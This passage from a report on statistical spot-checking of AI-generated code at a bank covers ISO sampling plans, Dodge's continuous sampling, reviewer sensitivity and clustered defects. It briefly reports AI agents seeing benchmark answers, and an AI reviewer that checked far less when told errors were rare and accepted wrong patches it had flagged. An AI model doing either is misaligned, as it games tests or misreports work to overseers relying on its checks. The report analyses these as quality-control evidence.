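| Level of checking | Items | Defective items allowed | Chance of passing at 1.5% | Chance of passing at 5% | Defect rate that a pass rules out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 99% | 76% | 15% |
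| Normal | 125 | 5 | 99% | 40% | 8% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 88% | 12% | 6% |

Normal checking requires reviewers to read more than twice as many items as the 59-item plan, yet it passes a batch with a 5% defect rate eight times as often. It is designed to protect the producer from losing good batches. A bank that wants to tell its supervisor that fewer than 5% of the changes are defective needs a plan that rarely passes batches with a 5% defect rate.

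ISO strongly advises anyone inspecting a single, isolated batch to consult the operating characteristic curves, and it points to a separate part of the standard with plans based on the quality that should rarely pass. The 2026 edition no longer prints a curve for each plan, so users have to calculate their own by following its instructions. ISO also says that both risks need strict control when sampling is done for regulatory reasons.

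### Moving between reduced, normal and tightened checking

The tables protect the user mainly through rules for switching between levels of checking. Checking usually starts at the middle level, called normal. Under the usual rules, it is tightened if two batches out of five consecutive ones are rejected, and returns to normal after five batches in a row are accepted. If batches keep failing under tightened checking, sampling stops until the producer has improved the process. A bank would then have to read everything the tool writes or stop using it.

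Good results can lead to reduced checking. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains the score ISO uses to decide when. With an acceptance number of zero or one, each accepted batch adds two points and a rejection resets the score to zero. The usual threshold is 30 points, or 15 accepted batches in a row. Production must also be steady, and whoever is responsible for the inspection must agree.

These rules suit a factory that ships several batches a day. A bank with monthly batches would need more than a year to qualify for reduced checking, and five months to return from tightened to normal checking. By then it may have replaced the AI model, in which case the record should start again. ISO intends the tables for a series of batches from one producer and one production process, with a separate series for each process.

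In 1969, the statistician Romboski proposed a scheme that reacts faster. The sample size stays the same, but the acceptance number drops immediately after a rejected batch and rises again after an accepted one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example in which reviewers read 20 items and allow one defective item under normal checking and none under tightened checking. At an 8% defect rate, 52% of batches would pass under normal checking alone, but only 28% pass in the long run under the scheme. At a 2% defect rate, the share that passes falls only from 94% to 92%.

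Those percentages are averages over many batches. If an AI tool suddenly gets worse in June, June's batch still goes through normal checking and has a 52% chance of passing. Switching rules protect the users of later batches, so they can't make up for a plan that is too weak for the current batch.

The 2026 edition adds an option to skip inspection of some randomly chosen batches if the producer's record is good enough. This can make sense for bolts from a trusted supplier, but a regulated organisation that skips April's batch has no sample from April and can only show its supervisor good results from other months.

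### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Code changes usually arrive one at a time, and engineers may not want to wait for a batch to fill up. Harold Dodge published a plan for this situation in 1943. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes how inspectors check every item until they have seen a set number of sound ones in a row, then check only a random fraction. As soon as they find a defective item, they return to checking everything.

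A bank might require 60 sound changes in a row and then read each change with a probability of one in ten. A random choice is better than reading every tenth change, because engineers could otherwise work out which changes will have a reader. The long-run share of changes that reviewers read depends on the defect rate p:

share read = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − p)^60)

Reviewers read 11% of the output when the defect rate is 0.1%, 17% at 1% and 71% at 5%. The share rises automatically as the tool gets worse. If reviewers repair each defect they find, the average defect rate after review never exceeds about 1.8%. It reaches that peak when the tool's own rate is about 3.4%, because defects are then common enough to do harm but still rare enough to allow long stretches of sampling.

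Dodge assumed a stable process. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the average without that assumption, but in the bank's example the limit rises from 1.8% to about 13%. This worst case occurs when every change is defective during sampling and sound during full review. On average, nine defective changes get through before reviewers catch the tenth, and 60 sound ones follow, so nine out of every 70 changes are defective and unread. Hryniewicz reports the criticism that only an "evil demon" who knew the inspector's every move could produce this pattern. A sudden drop in quality is more realistic.

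But even then, an average of nine defective changes go live unread before a reviewer catches one, however high the defect rate is. Reviewers who return to full review should therefore also check earlier changes. In one later variant of Dodge's plan, inspectors do some of this by checking the rest of the group that the defective item came from. In another variant, they resume full review only if a second defect soon follows the first. This makes the workload less erratic but weakens the protection against a sudden drop in quality.

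Dodge's plan limits a long-run average, so it doesn't support claims about a particular month. A bank that has to report on March's changes would still need a random sample from March.

### What a rejection must trigger

Suppose a tool produces batches of 1,000 changes with a 5% defect rate, and the bank uses the 59-item plan. About 95% of the batches fail. If the bank repairs only the defects in the sample and then releases the batch, the verdict has no effect on what customers receive, and about 4.7% of the changes are still defective. If the bank reviews each rejected batch in full and repairs what it finds, the average defect rate falls to about 0.2%, assuming that the reviewers find everything.

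Drawing a new sample from the same batch is no better. Each new draw gives the bad batch about a 5% chance of passing, and after ten draws the chance that it has passed at least once is about 39%, even before counting the repairs. ISO forbids the producer to resubmit a rejected batch until someone has re-examined every item and the producer is satisfied that every defective one has been corrected or replaced.

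At ten minutes per change, reading the other 941 changes takes about 157 hours, and the bank has to plan for this before it adopts the rule. If it doesn't have enough reviewers, it can withhold the batch, or discard it and have the work redone, which creates a new batch that needs its own sample. ISO also allows the responsible authority to scrap a rejected batch or hold it for more information. If the changes are already live, the bank may have to roll them back while the review goes on. It shouldn't raise the acceptance number after seeing the result.

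The second task is to find the cause. A full review repairs March's changes, but the same tool with the same instructions will probably produce similar defects in April, so the bank should also correct the instructions, the source material or the tool. Finding one cause doesn't replace the full review, because the batch may contain defects with other causes that the sample missed. Some rejections also have no special cause. Under the 59-item plan, a tool with a steady 1% defect rate will have 45% of its batches rejected, and a team that looks for a new fault each time will waste many hours. The full review helps here too, because it shows whether the batch had ten defects or fifty.

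Reviewers still have to repair any defective items they find in an accepted batch, since ISO doesn't let a producer supply known defects just because the batch passed. For critical defects, the standard allows the responsible authority to demand inspection of every item from the start, or to reject a batch as soon as one such defect appears. A bank could treat any change that exposes customer accounts as a critical defect. If one turns up among 124 sampled changes, the bank should stop the release and read the whole batch, even if its plan allows two defective items.

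## What happens to the numbers when reviewers miss defects?

The sample sizes and pass rates so far assume that reviewers recognise every defective item they read. If they recognise 60% of them, a batch with a 5% defect rate passes the 59-item plan about 17% of the time instead of 5%. The bank can't see this in its results, because reviewers record the defects they miss as sound items.

The 60% is the reviewer sensitivity, the probability that a reviewer recognises a defective item as defective. Correcting a sample size for it takes one small change to the formula, but estimating it takes much more work.

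### Putting sensitivity into the formula

A random item leads to a correct finding only if it is defective and the reviewer recognises the defect. With a defect rate p and a sensitivity s, the chance of this is p × s, which takes the place of p:

detection power = 1 − (1 − p × s)^n

At a 1% defect rate and 60% sensitivity, p × s is 0.6%. For 95% power, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.994), which rounds up to 498 items, compared with 299 if reviewers caught every defect. A bank that stopped at 299 would have only 83% power.

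| Sensitivity | Items to rule out 5% | Items to rule out 1% | Items to rule out 0.1% | Upper bound after 60 clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 4.9% |
| 80% | 74 | 373 | 3,744 | 6.1% |
| 60% | 99 | 498 | 4,992 | 8.1% |
| 50% | 119 | 598 | 5,990 | 9.7% |
| 30% | 199 | 998 | 9,985 | 16.2% |

Dividing the figure in the top row by the sensitivity gives nearly the same answers, and this works for the upper bound too.

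Reading more items can't always make up for low sensitivity. If a batch of 100 documents contains one defective document, a reviewer with 60% sensitivity who reads all 100 still has a 40% chance of missing it. Full review of rejected batches also removes fewer defects. For a tool with a 5% defect rate under the 59-item plan, full review lowers the average defect rate to about 0.2% with perfect sensitivity, but only to about 2.5% with 60% sensitivity. The rate stays higher because more bad batches pass and each full review misses an average of 40% of the defects.

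An average sensitivity can also hide a type of defect that reviewers often miss. Suppose half the defective changes contain a logic error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and the other half lack a permission check, which they catch 30% of the time. The average is 60%, so at a 1% defect rate, reviewing 498 items still gives a 95% chance of finding at least one defect. But the chance of finding at least one missing permission check is only about 53%.

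For judging a batch, reviewers' time is better spent reading more items than having two people read each one. If two reviewers each catch 60% of defects and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%, and the bank needs 356 items at a 1% defect rate. That takes 712 readings, compared with 498 if one person reads each item. Double reading makes more sense where the number of items is fixed, as in a full review.

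### False alarms and the second judgement

Reviewers, even expert ones, also flag sound items, as the maintainers in METR's study did with some of the human-written patches. If reviewers flag 2% of sound items, a batch with no defects has a 70% chance of failing the 59-item plan.

A second person should check each flagged item against the written requirement, and only confirmed defects should count. This adds little work because reviewers flag few items, but it can lower sensitivity. If the first reviewer catches 60% of defective items and the second person confirms 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 54%, and the sample needed at a 1% defect rate grows from 498 items to 554. Any measurement of sensitivity should cover both steps.

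If the aim is to estimate the defect rate, arithmetic can replace the second judgement:

defect rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If reviewers flag 5% of the items, with a 2% false-alarm rate and 60% sensitivity, the estimated defect rate is 5.2%. If the false-alarm rate is actually 4%, the estimate falls to 1.8%. When defects are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can cause a large error in the estimate. The bank also still doesn't know which flagged items to repair.

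### A sample-size calculation from AI evaluation

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) work through the same correction in an appendix to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They were looking for flaws in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. Their items were transcripts of AI agents taking these tests, which both humans and AI "scanners" graded. A typical defect was that the agent could see the answer.

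To rule out a 5% rate of flawed transcripts at 95% confidence, they planned for about 75 clean transcripts with human graders, assuming 80% sensitivity, and about 120 with scanners, assuming 50%. These figures match the table above. For a 2.5% rate, the appendix gives 99 transcripts with perfect sensitivity and 199 with 50% sensitivity, but those numbers are correct for a 3% rate. For 2.5%, the formula gives 119 and 239.

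The calculation assumes no false alarms, because a second grader confirms each flag. Without that step, the sample would have to be much larger, and nobody could rule out a defect rate below the graders' false-alarm rate.

Estimating the rate, rather than ruling one out, takes about 200 transcripts for a margin of error under five percentage points if the true rate is below 10%. Measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes the most work. About 100 confirmed flawed transcripts are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 8.5 points, but if one transcript in ten is flawed, someone has to read about 1,000 to find them. Mohl and colleagues had fewer than 100. For one type of flaw, they had only ten confirmed cases, and the 95% interval for the better scanner's sensitivity ran from 42% to 100%.

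Their results show that assuming a sensitivity is risky. They had called 50% a conservative assumption for scanners, but when they measured two scanner models on four types of flaw, five of the eight sensitivities were below 50%. The lowest was 17%. At that sensitivity, ruling out a 5% rate takes 351 transcripts. Both scanners were mid-priced models from earlier in 2026, and newer models may do better. They did not measure the 80% assumed for humans, because they treated the human grades as the truth.

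### How much human reviewers catch

Few controlled studies seem to have measured the share of defects that people catch in AI-written code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites one controlled experiment in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of an AI-written review. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they were neither faster nor more confident. The AI review had drawn their attention to what it covered. These results don't give a sensitivity, but they are a reason not to assume that AI comments raise it for serious defects.

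In *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025) asked four experienced inspectors to look for usability problems in 16 screenshots of a prototype for children's intensive care units. Working alone, the inspectors found between 16 and 34 genuine defects each. Between them they found 72 different defects, and the average inspector found 34% of those 72.

Even 34% overstates the share of defects the average inspector found, because the 72 were not all the defects. Two AI models found another 55 that none of the inspectors had reported. The average inspector found about 19% of these 127, and there may be more that nobody found. More time helped only up to a point. The inspector who took 170 minutes found 30 defects, while one who took 95 minutes found 34.

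These percentages are shares of individual defects, but a reviewer needs to notice only one defect to fail an item. If a document has three defects and the reviewer has an independent 34% chance of noticing each, the chance of noticing at least one is 71%. Sensitivity per item is therefore higher for items with many defects, and it falls as the AI tool improves and its bad documents start to have only one defect each.

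### Why rare defects are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people get worse at finding something when it is rarely there. Their volunteers looked for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. According to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

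Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which trained readers missed 30% of the cancers in a set of breast scans during ordinary clinical work, where few scans show cancer, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test set where many scans showed cancer.

Detection also depends on how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who often sees clumsy error messages and almost never sees a leak of customer data may likewise be better at finding the messages than the leaks.

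Rare defects therefore require a larger sample for a second reason, which is that the reviewer is more likely to miss each one in the sample. If the volunteers' results carried over to code, a bank that measured 93% sensitivity in a test where half the changes were defective would plan to sample 321 items to rule out a 1% defect rate. But sensitivity in real work at that defect rate would be 70%, so the bank would need 427 items.

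Simple remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases among the real ones did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. It also notes that a habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly can be part of the problem.

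All these experiments tested people looking at images. Reading a code change for ten minutes is a different task, and a reviewer who has to answer a written question about each requirement is less likely to answer "no" too quickly. The size of the effect may differ in code review, but a bank has no good reason to assume that its reviewers are unaffected.

### Approval without real checking

Reviewers can also miss defects because they barely look. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed pull requests in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Among those without signs of AI use, the share with a formal review by another person stayed at about 80%, but by June 2026 the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level. For pull requests that used AI, the number of comments per thousand lines was 36% of that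 level, and the share with a formal review was typically about eight percentage points lower. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for the group with the heaviest automation, fewer than 30% of pull requests had a human review.

Fewer comments are only indirect evidence of weaker checking, because the code may have improved or AI reviewers may now raise the obvious points first. But the drop does show that the rate of approvals can stay steady even when what reviewers do changes greatly.

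An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* tests one possible cause of missed defects, the reviewer's belief that the work is probably fine. The reviewer was an AI model that checked one-page briefs, each with nine figures from company filings and some with one planted error. It could look up any figure, and its instructions stated how much time each lookup took and the penalty for missing an error. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer looked up at least one figure in every brief and missed no errors. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

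The whole difference arises because the model checked less. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected the error. Telling the model to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 such reviews, it called the figure unverified but looked up nothing.

According to the paper, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It tested one model, whose instructions stated the costs. In another part of the experiment, almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and an engineer may not behave that way.

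The same paper has a mathematical model of a checker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to missed errors. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. The best policy is then not to check if fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the checker spends just enough time for 0.85% of drafts to go out with an error. The checker's sensitivity is therefore 83% when 5% of drafts are wrong, 58% at 2% and 15% at 1%.

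That policy makes a spot-check unreliable, though it may be sensible for someone with drafts to finish. At a 1% defect rate, a spot-check by such a reviewer would need nearly 2,000 items instead of 299. Reviewers in a spot-check should do the same work on every item, such as checking each figure against its source, however good they believe the tool to be. Nobody should tell them before a review that last month's sample was clean.

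### Defects that the item alone doesn't reveal

AI reviewers are much easier to test than people, and tests of them show how much sensitivity depends on what the reviewer can see. Yang and colleagues traced known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 open-source cases within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, partly because more of its bugs can't be recognised without knowledge of the wider project. Bugs were also harder to find when they were less severe or in large changes.

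The 71.9% covers only bugs that people eventually found and fixed, so it probably overstates the share of all bugs. It also leaves out false alarms.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that are errors only because they break an industry rule. In one, the code schedules aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles reach their limits, but the rule requires it when either does. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed about the rule and which AI model reviewed it. Each test used only five short functions, so the exact rates mean little.

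In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. An AI reviewer that saw only the document found 88% of the defects visible in it, such as a claim of ten events next to a list of twelve. In 423 chances to find a conflict with a requirement that appeared only in the conversation behind the document, it succeeded once. When it also had the conversation, it succeeded 416 times. Farrag had excluded conflicts that a reader could spot from the document alone, so a figure near zero was expected without the conversation. AI models also judged whether each review had found each defect, and Farrag corrected for their errors with a formula like the one for false alarms above.

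Reviewers in a human spot-check need the requirement along with the item. If they have no means of recognising a defect, their sensitivity to it is zero, and they will miss it however large the sample is.

A reviewer may see the defect and still pass the item. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches. In one setting, the model accepted 28 wrong patches, although it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The model may have treated the missing behaviour as something the issue didn't require. People can make the same judgement, so reviewers should write down every concern, and the second person should also check concerns about items that passed. If an AI grader decides which items humans see, they can't catch the defects it misses.

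### Measuring sensitivity with seeded defects

A seeded defect is a known defect added to the review sample to measure sensitivity and removed afterwards. Someone not involved in the review copies some sound items, puts one realistic defect into each copy and mixes the copies into the sample in random order. The reviewers may know that seeds exist, but not how many or where. The copies must stay outside the system that releases code or sends letters, and they don't count towards the sample size.

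If the reviewers find 18 of 30 seeds, the estimated sensitivity is 60%. With so few seeds, the exact 95% interval runs from about 41% to 77%, so at a 1% defect rate the bank needs between 388 and 730 items.

The cautious choice is to plan with the 41%. After 60 clean items, this gives an upper bound of about 12%, compared with 8.1% at a sensitivity of 60% and 4.9% for perfect reviewers. The bank should also claim 92.5% confidence instead of 95%, because the chance that the true sensitivity is below the interval, which is at most 2.5%, adds to the 5% risk in the sample.

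More seeds narrow the interval. If reviewers find 60 of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Reading 100 seeds at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, but the bank can spread them over several months and combine the results, as long as the reviewers and their instructions stay the same.

The main weakness of seeding is that planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. In the experiment with company filings, one kind of planted error was a figure from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the draft. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Mohl and colleagues also planted flaws while developing their scanners. The scanners almost always flagged an agent that announced it had seen the answer, but real agents rarely do this, and the researchers left planted cases out of their final test.

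Real defects from the past are better for testing reviewers. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build their own test from their project's history, and a bank could give its reviewers old changes as they stood before anyone found the bug. The test should include bugs that escaped the original review. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging but only 64.2% of those they found later, so a test made only from the first group would overstate a reviewer's ability. The bank should also avoid changes that its reviewers remember. Even then, the test can't represent kinds of bugs that nobody has ever noticed.

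Seeds also make defects more common, and people find a larger share of defects when defects are common. A separate test session with many seeds therefore tends to overstate sensitivity in ordinary work, as the breast-scan results suggest. This problem mostly disappears if the seeds are in the actual spot-check, because reviewers then read the real items under the same conditions. Reviewers may still miss rare kinds of defect that have no seeds more often than the average suggests.

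### Estimating missed defects with two reviewers

The other method needs no planted defects. Two people review the same items without talking to each other, and someone compares the confirmed defective items on their lists. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a sensitivity of 60%. If 12 is 60% of the total, the total is 20:

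estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 different defective items, which leaves an estimated four that neither found. The second reviewer's estimated sensitivity is 10 of 20, or 50%. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in the next catch.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The 95% interval for the first reviewer's sensitivity, based on 6 out of 10, is 26% to 88%, so the total could be anywhere from the 16 defects already found to about 46.

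The calculation assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding a defect doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both tend to find the easy defects and miss the hard ones. If the batch also contained ten defective items that broke a rule neither reviewer knew, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 20 instead of 30.

Farrag's data show how large this error can be. The documents omitted 141 decisions that they should have contained, and the same AI model reviewed each document three times without the conversation. It found 79 of the omissions every time, 19 some of the time and 43 never. If the misses had been independent, only seven or eight omissions would have escaped all three reviews. On average, two of the reviews would find 88 omissions each, with about 82 in common, which gives an estimated total of 95 instead of 141. Two people should differ more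 than two runs of one model, but colleagues with the same training and checklist will still miss some of the same defects.

The estimate can also be too high if the two reviewers look for different things. In the usability study by Campos and colleagues, the inspectors found 72 defects, and the two AI models found 33 of those plus 55 others. The formula gives 72 × 88 / 33, or 192 defects, which is 65 more than the 127 actually found. Some of those 65 may not exist, since the AI models and the inspectors may have concentrated on different kinds of problem.

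The two-reviewer method also requires enough defects to compare. A sample of 498 items at a 1% defect rate contains about five defective ones, too few for a useful estimate. A clean sample has no known defects, so only seeded defects can measure sensitivity in that case. The two-reviewer method is better suited to the full review of a rejected batch. Someone has to read the whole batch anyway, and a second person can independently read a random part of it to estimate how much the first is missing.

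## What if defects cluster, or the AI model changes?

Even if reviewers miss nothing, a clean sample can be weaker evidence than the formulas suggest, because AI defects often come in groups. If a bank's AI tool takes fees from an outdated document, every letter that quotes a fee may be wrong. A faulty template, an unclear prompt or a misunderstood requirement can also cause defects in many items. A cluster is a group of items that share such a possible cause, for example all the code changes from one request.

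Changes over time cause a related problem, because the bank may replace the model, instructions or source documents after a clean sample.

### Evidence that AI errors repeat

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, with AI coding agents instead of human programmers. The agents produced 48 working programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake, and other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Using different programming languages and different companies' agents did not prevent the overlap.

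*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency across 224 programming problems and 12 models. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others. Both experiments also compare repeated attempts at the same task, while a bank's batch contains mostly different tasks.

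*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) comes closer to the bank's situation. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues had six models write different web applications and listed the security weaknesses that tended to accompany each feature, such as a login page. In one test, they applied a model's list to a kind of application they had left out when compiling it. The list correctly predicted at least one weakness in up to 86% of those applications. This test was fairly easy to pass, since the lists predicted several weaknesses per application, but the result suggests that a model repeats some of the same weaknesses from one task to another.

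Defects can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that three models given identical prompts produced the same kinds of weakness in the same places. But errors in source material don't always carry over into the output. In *SoK* (2025), six models reproduced only slightly more vulnerabilities after seeing insecure code than after seeing a corrected version, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A wrong fee in a source document may well carry over more easily, because the model has little information to show that it is wrong.

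### What 300 clustered items are worth

Suppose a batch of 1,000 items came from 100 requests, ten items from each, and the AI tool misinterpreted one request, so all ten of its items are defective. If reviewers read 300 items picked at random from the whole batch, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them is defective. If reviewers instead pick 30 requests at random and read all ten items from each, they still read 300 items, but the chance is only 30% because their sample has to include the one bad request.

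A random draw from the whole list therefore keeps a conclusion about that batch valid, however the defects cluster. But reviewers may prefer to read whole requests so that they only have to understand each one once. Even with a random draw, clustering weakens claims about the tool's long-run defect rate, because items from the same request provide partly overlapping information.

The design effect measures this loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and gives this approximation for clusters of equal size:

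design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items that reviewers read from each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that lies between clusters rather than within them. The correlation is 0 if a defect in one item doesn't change the chance that other items in its cluster are defective, and 1 if every cluster is either entirely sound or entirely defective. With a 1% defect rate and a ρ of 0.3, an item has about a 31% chance of being defective if another item in its cluster is defective.

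Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry about as much information. For 300 items in clusters of ten with a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the sample is equivalent to about 81 independent items. If all 300 are clean, the upper bound on the defect rate is about 3/81, or 3.7%, compared with 1% for 300 independent items.

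A ρ of about 0.3 is realistic for some AI output. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured a ρ of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers, in groups of about 20, gave only as much information as 407 independent answers. That study recorded whether AI models named individuals, though, and defects in a bank's code may cluster more or less.

### Reading fewer items from more clusters

The remedy is to spread the same reading over more clusters. The table assumes 300 clean items and a ρ of 0.3:

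| Clusters | Items read from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Upper bound (rule of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 150 | 2 | 1.3 | 231 | 1.3% |
| 60 | 5 | 2.2 | 136 | 2.2% |
| 30 | 10 | 3.7 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 30 | 9.7 | 31 | 9.7% |

Reading more items from the same clusters soon adds little information. However many items people read, each cluster is worth at most 1/ρ independent items (3.3 here), so 30 clusters are worth at most 100.

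Reading more than one item per cluster can save time overall, because reviewers have to understand the request behind each cluster. Suppose understanding a request takes 20 minutes and reading each item takes another ten. To get as much information as 300 independent items would give, reviewers would need about 150 hours if they read one item per request, 130 hours if they read two, and 222 hours if they read ten.

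To plan this, the bank has to record the request, template, source documents and model version used to produce each item. An item can belong to several clusters at once, so a sample spread over many requests may still depend on a single template. The bank should therefore also check how many templates and source documents its sample covers.

### When nobody knows ρ

Using the design effect in the rule of three is only an approximation when a sample contains few or no defects. The design effect describes the spread of an average, but the chance of finding no defects also depends on how they are distributed among the clusters. For the 300 clean items, the approximation gives an upper bound of 3.7%. The bound is 2.3% under a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own defect rate drawn from a beta distribution, and 3.1% if some clusters have no defects and all the others share one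 defect rate. The approximation is therefore conservative in both cases, provided that ρ is 0.3.

A sample with no defects can't confirm that value of ρ, because ρ describes how defects cluster. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) had this problem because the outcome of interest never occurred in its 141 trials. The upper bound on the outcome's rate was 2.7% without accounting for clustering, 8.8% with an assumed ρ of 0.1, and 27% with a ρ of 0.5. The bound rose this much because the trials came from only a few configurations.

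The cautious solution is to assume that ρ is 1. Each cluster then counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for test questions whose results always agree. For 30 clean clusters, the upper bound is about 10%. A bank that wants to claim a lower figure needs evidence about ρ from batches that contained defects. The full review of a rejected batch is a good source.

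The estimate of ρ should use pass/fail verdicts, not quality scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) warns that the correlation between scores can't replace this calculation, and that the effective sample size can change with the pass mark. Serious and minor defects may therefore need separate estimates.

### A result that disappeared after correction

Clustering can also mislead a bank that compares two tools. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested four AI code-review setups on eight files with planted defects. Each setup reviewed every file three times, for a total of 24 runs per setup. Three were versions of Kwon's own system, and the fourth was an outside tool.

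A version that reviewed each file twice found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 for a version that reviewed it once. If the runs were independent, two equally good setups would differ by at least this much only 1.7% of the time. Another two-pass version found the defect in 18 runs, compared with 9 for the outside tool, a difference that would occur 1.9% of the time under the same assumptions. Researchers usually treat anything below 5% as statistically significant.

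But repeated runs on the same file added little information. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and setup, the setup found the defect either every time or never. Kwon therefore repeated the tests with the file as the unit. In the first comparison, only five files gave different results for the two setups, and two passes did better on all five. Equally good setups would produce such a one-sided result 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%, of the time. The figure for the second comparison rose to 10.9%, so neither result remained significant.

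Kwon no longer claims a difference between any of the setups. Kwon also retracted the original explanation for the gain from a second pass, that each AI reviewer could see another's findings. A version that hid those findings did at least as well as one that showed them. More runs on the same eight files wouldn't settle the matter, and Kwon estimates that a new test would need 12 to 25 files.

This is a small preprint in which Kwon tested Kwon's own system, so it provides little evidence about whether a second pass helps. Besides ignoring clustering, the original analysis didn't adjust for Kwon's four comparisons. That adjustment alone would have raised both figures to 6.8%.

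### When the model, prompt or tool changes

A new AI model is a new process, so earlier clean samples are not reliable evidence about its work. A bank that had been adding 180 earlier clean items to its 60 new ones must drop them, which raises its Bayesian upper figure from 1.2% back to 4.8%. Any reduction in checking based on the old model's record should end too.

A mid-month model change is easy to overlook. If the new model wrote 400 of the 1,000 changes, a random sample of 60 will include only about 24 of its changes, so finding no defects supports an upper bound no tighter than about 12% on its defect rate. It is better to close the batch on the day the model changes and sample later work separately.

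Changing an AI agent's instructions, source documents or tools can also create a new process. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the share of fully correct programs ranged from under 30% to 80% between models, but only from 38% to 43% between prompting styles. Those styles differed only in general advice, such as to reason step by step or to be creative. A bank's prompt may state who can approve a payment, and an error in that rule could do more harm than a change of model.

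A better model may still repeat the old one's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared wrong answers more often. In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. Both findings may be right because the tasks and measures differ, but a bank can't assume that a new model has kept the old defects or that it has lost them.

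The bank may not know that something has changed. Two of Kwon's setups began with identical stored prompts, yet their first passes found the planted defect in 15 of 24 runs and 20 of 24 runs. Kwon had not recorded the model version or settings, so nobody can tell whether these had changed or the gap was ordinary variation. A bank should record the model version and settings with every item.

### Counting the items between defects

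A control chart can reveal changes that nobody announced. The g chart is suitable for rare defects. It plots the number of sound items between consecutive defective ones, so the plotted numbers get smaller when defects become more common. *A note on the g and h control charts* (Park and Wang, 2021) traces the chart to work from 1992 and reports wide use in healthcare.

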